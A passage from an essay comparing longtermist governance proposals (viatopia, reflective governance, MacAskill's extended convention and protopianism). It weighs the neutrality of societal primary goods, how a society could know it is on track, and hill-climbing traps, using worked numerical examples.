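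| Good reflective governance | Sound habits of thought and some basic moral values | Commit too early to one way of reflecting | Whoever takes part in a reliable process | It need not end |
| Choice Transition | Foresight, concern for the long term and coordination | Whatever the people steering forbid | Anyone able to steer, from voters to a dictator | Probably never, unless they give up control |
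| Extended convention | Human-level AI that does what people intend, and a leading country willing to call the convention | Whatever the temporary constitution forbids | Delegates from every country | The delegates stop extending it |

The newer proposals partly answer the circularity objection, because people no longer have to become secure before they start to reflect. They could, for example, decide how much surveillance to accept while still debating the value of privacy. But they would have less time to think before the most urgent choices. Under the original plan, a society would reflect for centuries before deciding who owned the galaxies, whereas MacAskill's convention might decide in a month, although the delegates could make the decision temporary.

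The proposals are weakest on who decides. The convention is the only one that names a body, and it gives the first move to whichever country leads in AI. The newer versions are also less clear about what is prohibited. Ord's ban on irreversible steps clearly rules out an early expedition to another galaxy, though borderline cases are hard to judge. A rule to "keep many futures possible" might allow one such expedition but not a thousand.

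### Whether the goods are neutral

Unlike Rawls's primary goods, which help a person pursue their own aims, societal primary goods help whoever controls a society pursue aims that some people may dread. For someone with a downside-focused view, abundance is good only after society has better values. Suppose they expect the future to be worth −30. If greater wealth and better technology let society do everything on ten times the scale, they should expect −300.

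Coordination and trade have the same weakness. Slave-owning states coordinated to return people who had escaped, and merchants profited from the slave trade. Even "very low catastrophic risk" depends on what one counts as a catastrophe. Letting better arguments win requires a standard for judging arguments, so a society that adopted this condition would face Carlsmith's problem of choosing how to reflect.

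Some items on the list are much less controversial than others. Nearly everyone, including people who distrust technology, gains if states can avoid a nuclear war. The list works better as proposals for each group to examine than as goods that everyone already wants. Groups that feared abundance could ask for safeguards against cruelty first, and the others would lose little by agreeing.

### Knowing whether society is on track

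MacAskill's 90 percent standard is demanding. If a society makes ten major choices and each preserves 98 percent of the value still possible, it ends up with 82 percent and misses a near-best future. Reaching 90 percent would require each choice to preserve about 99 percent. People who did not know which future was best could hardly notice errors that small.

People could judge the process without knowing its outcome, as parents judge a school without knowing what career their child will choose. MacAskill uses education as an example of something that keeps options open. But parents can see how earlier pupils turned out, whereas nobody can observe a civilization that has already reached its best future.

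Indirect checks could still provide some evidence. People could test whether their institutions corrected known mistakes, or whether good arguments from unpopular groups gained support. Suppose a society passes such a check 90 percent of the time if it is on track and 50 percent of the time if it is not. If people begin with a 10 percent probability that they are on track, one pass raises that probability to 17 percent, and three independent passes raise it to 39 percent. However, people would already need some idea of what a society on track looks like to choose checks that distinguish the two kinds of society this well.

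Compromise would make the judgment easier in some cases. If totalists and people with common-sense values divided the galaxies as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, both might get more than 99 percent of what they wanted, so society could be on track without settling who was right. The judgment would be harder if two groups both wanted as much happiness as possible but disagreed about which kind was best. If they split the universe equally, and each considered the other's kind of happiness a tenth as valuable as its own, each would rate the outcome at 55 percent of its ideal. They could both reach 90 percent only by creating lives that were nearly ideal on both views, and MacAskill guesses that such lives usually don't exist.

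### Improvement without a target

A protopian, who solves problems one at a time, needs no such standard. MacAskill objects that a protopian could not say which problem matters most. In the interview, Wiblin replied that an AI that might soon kill everyone is a near-term problem too. A protopian could also rank problems by size and by how easily people could solve them, much as a health ministry does, so the objection is convincing only against people who refuse to make such comparisons.

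A better objection is that small improvements can lead to a dead end. MacAskill compares protopianism to climbing a hill by always stepping upwards. Suppose life today is worth 10 and easy reforms would raise it to 20 but prevent any further progress. A harder course would make life worse at first, then lead to a future worth either 100 or 5. If the harder course had a 30 percent chance of success, its expected value would be 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 5 = 33.5, so people should take it. If the chance were below about 16 percent, they should prefer the easy reforms. To choose, they would need a rough idea of how good the distant future could be and how likely they were to reach it, and they don't have that information.

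The two approaches would often lead to the same recommendations, since most of MacAskill's societal primary goods are also solutions to present problems. Charbel Raphael, a commenter on the forum version of the essay, suggests combining them by letting small societies try out their own ideals, setting aside a budget for the most pressing problems, and using viatopia as a shared culture. He cites the UN Charter as an agreement that aligned countries without making them alike.

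Protopians also depend on being able to correct their mistakes. Adding just a rule against irreversible mistakes would give them much of what MacAskill wants from viatopia, without their having to say what 90 percent of the best future was. They would still disagree with him in some cases. If faster AI development would save millions of lives but slightly raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship, they could not use the rule to decide how large a rise to accept. MacAskill would put more weight on avoiding the dictatorship, because he thinks a near-best future could be vastly better than the one people would get by default.
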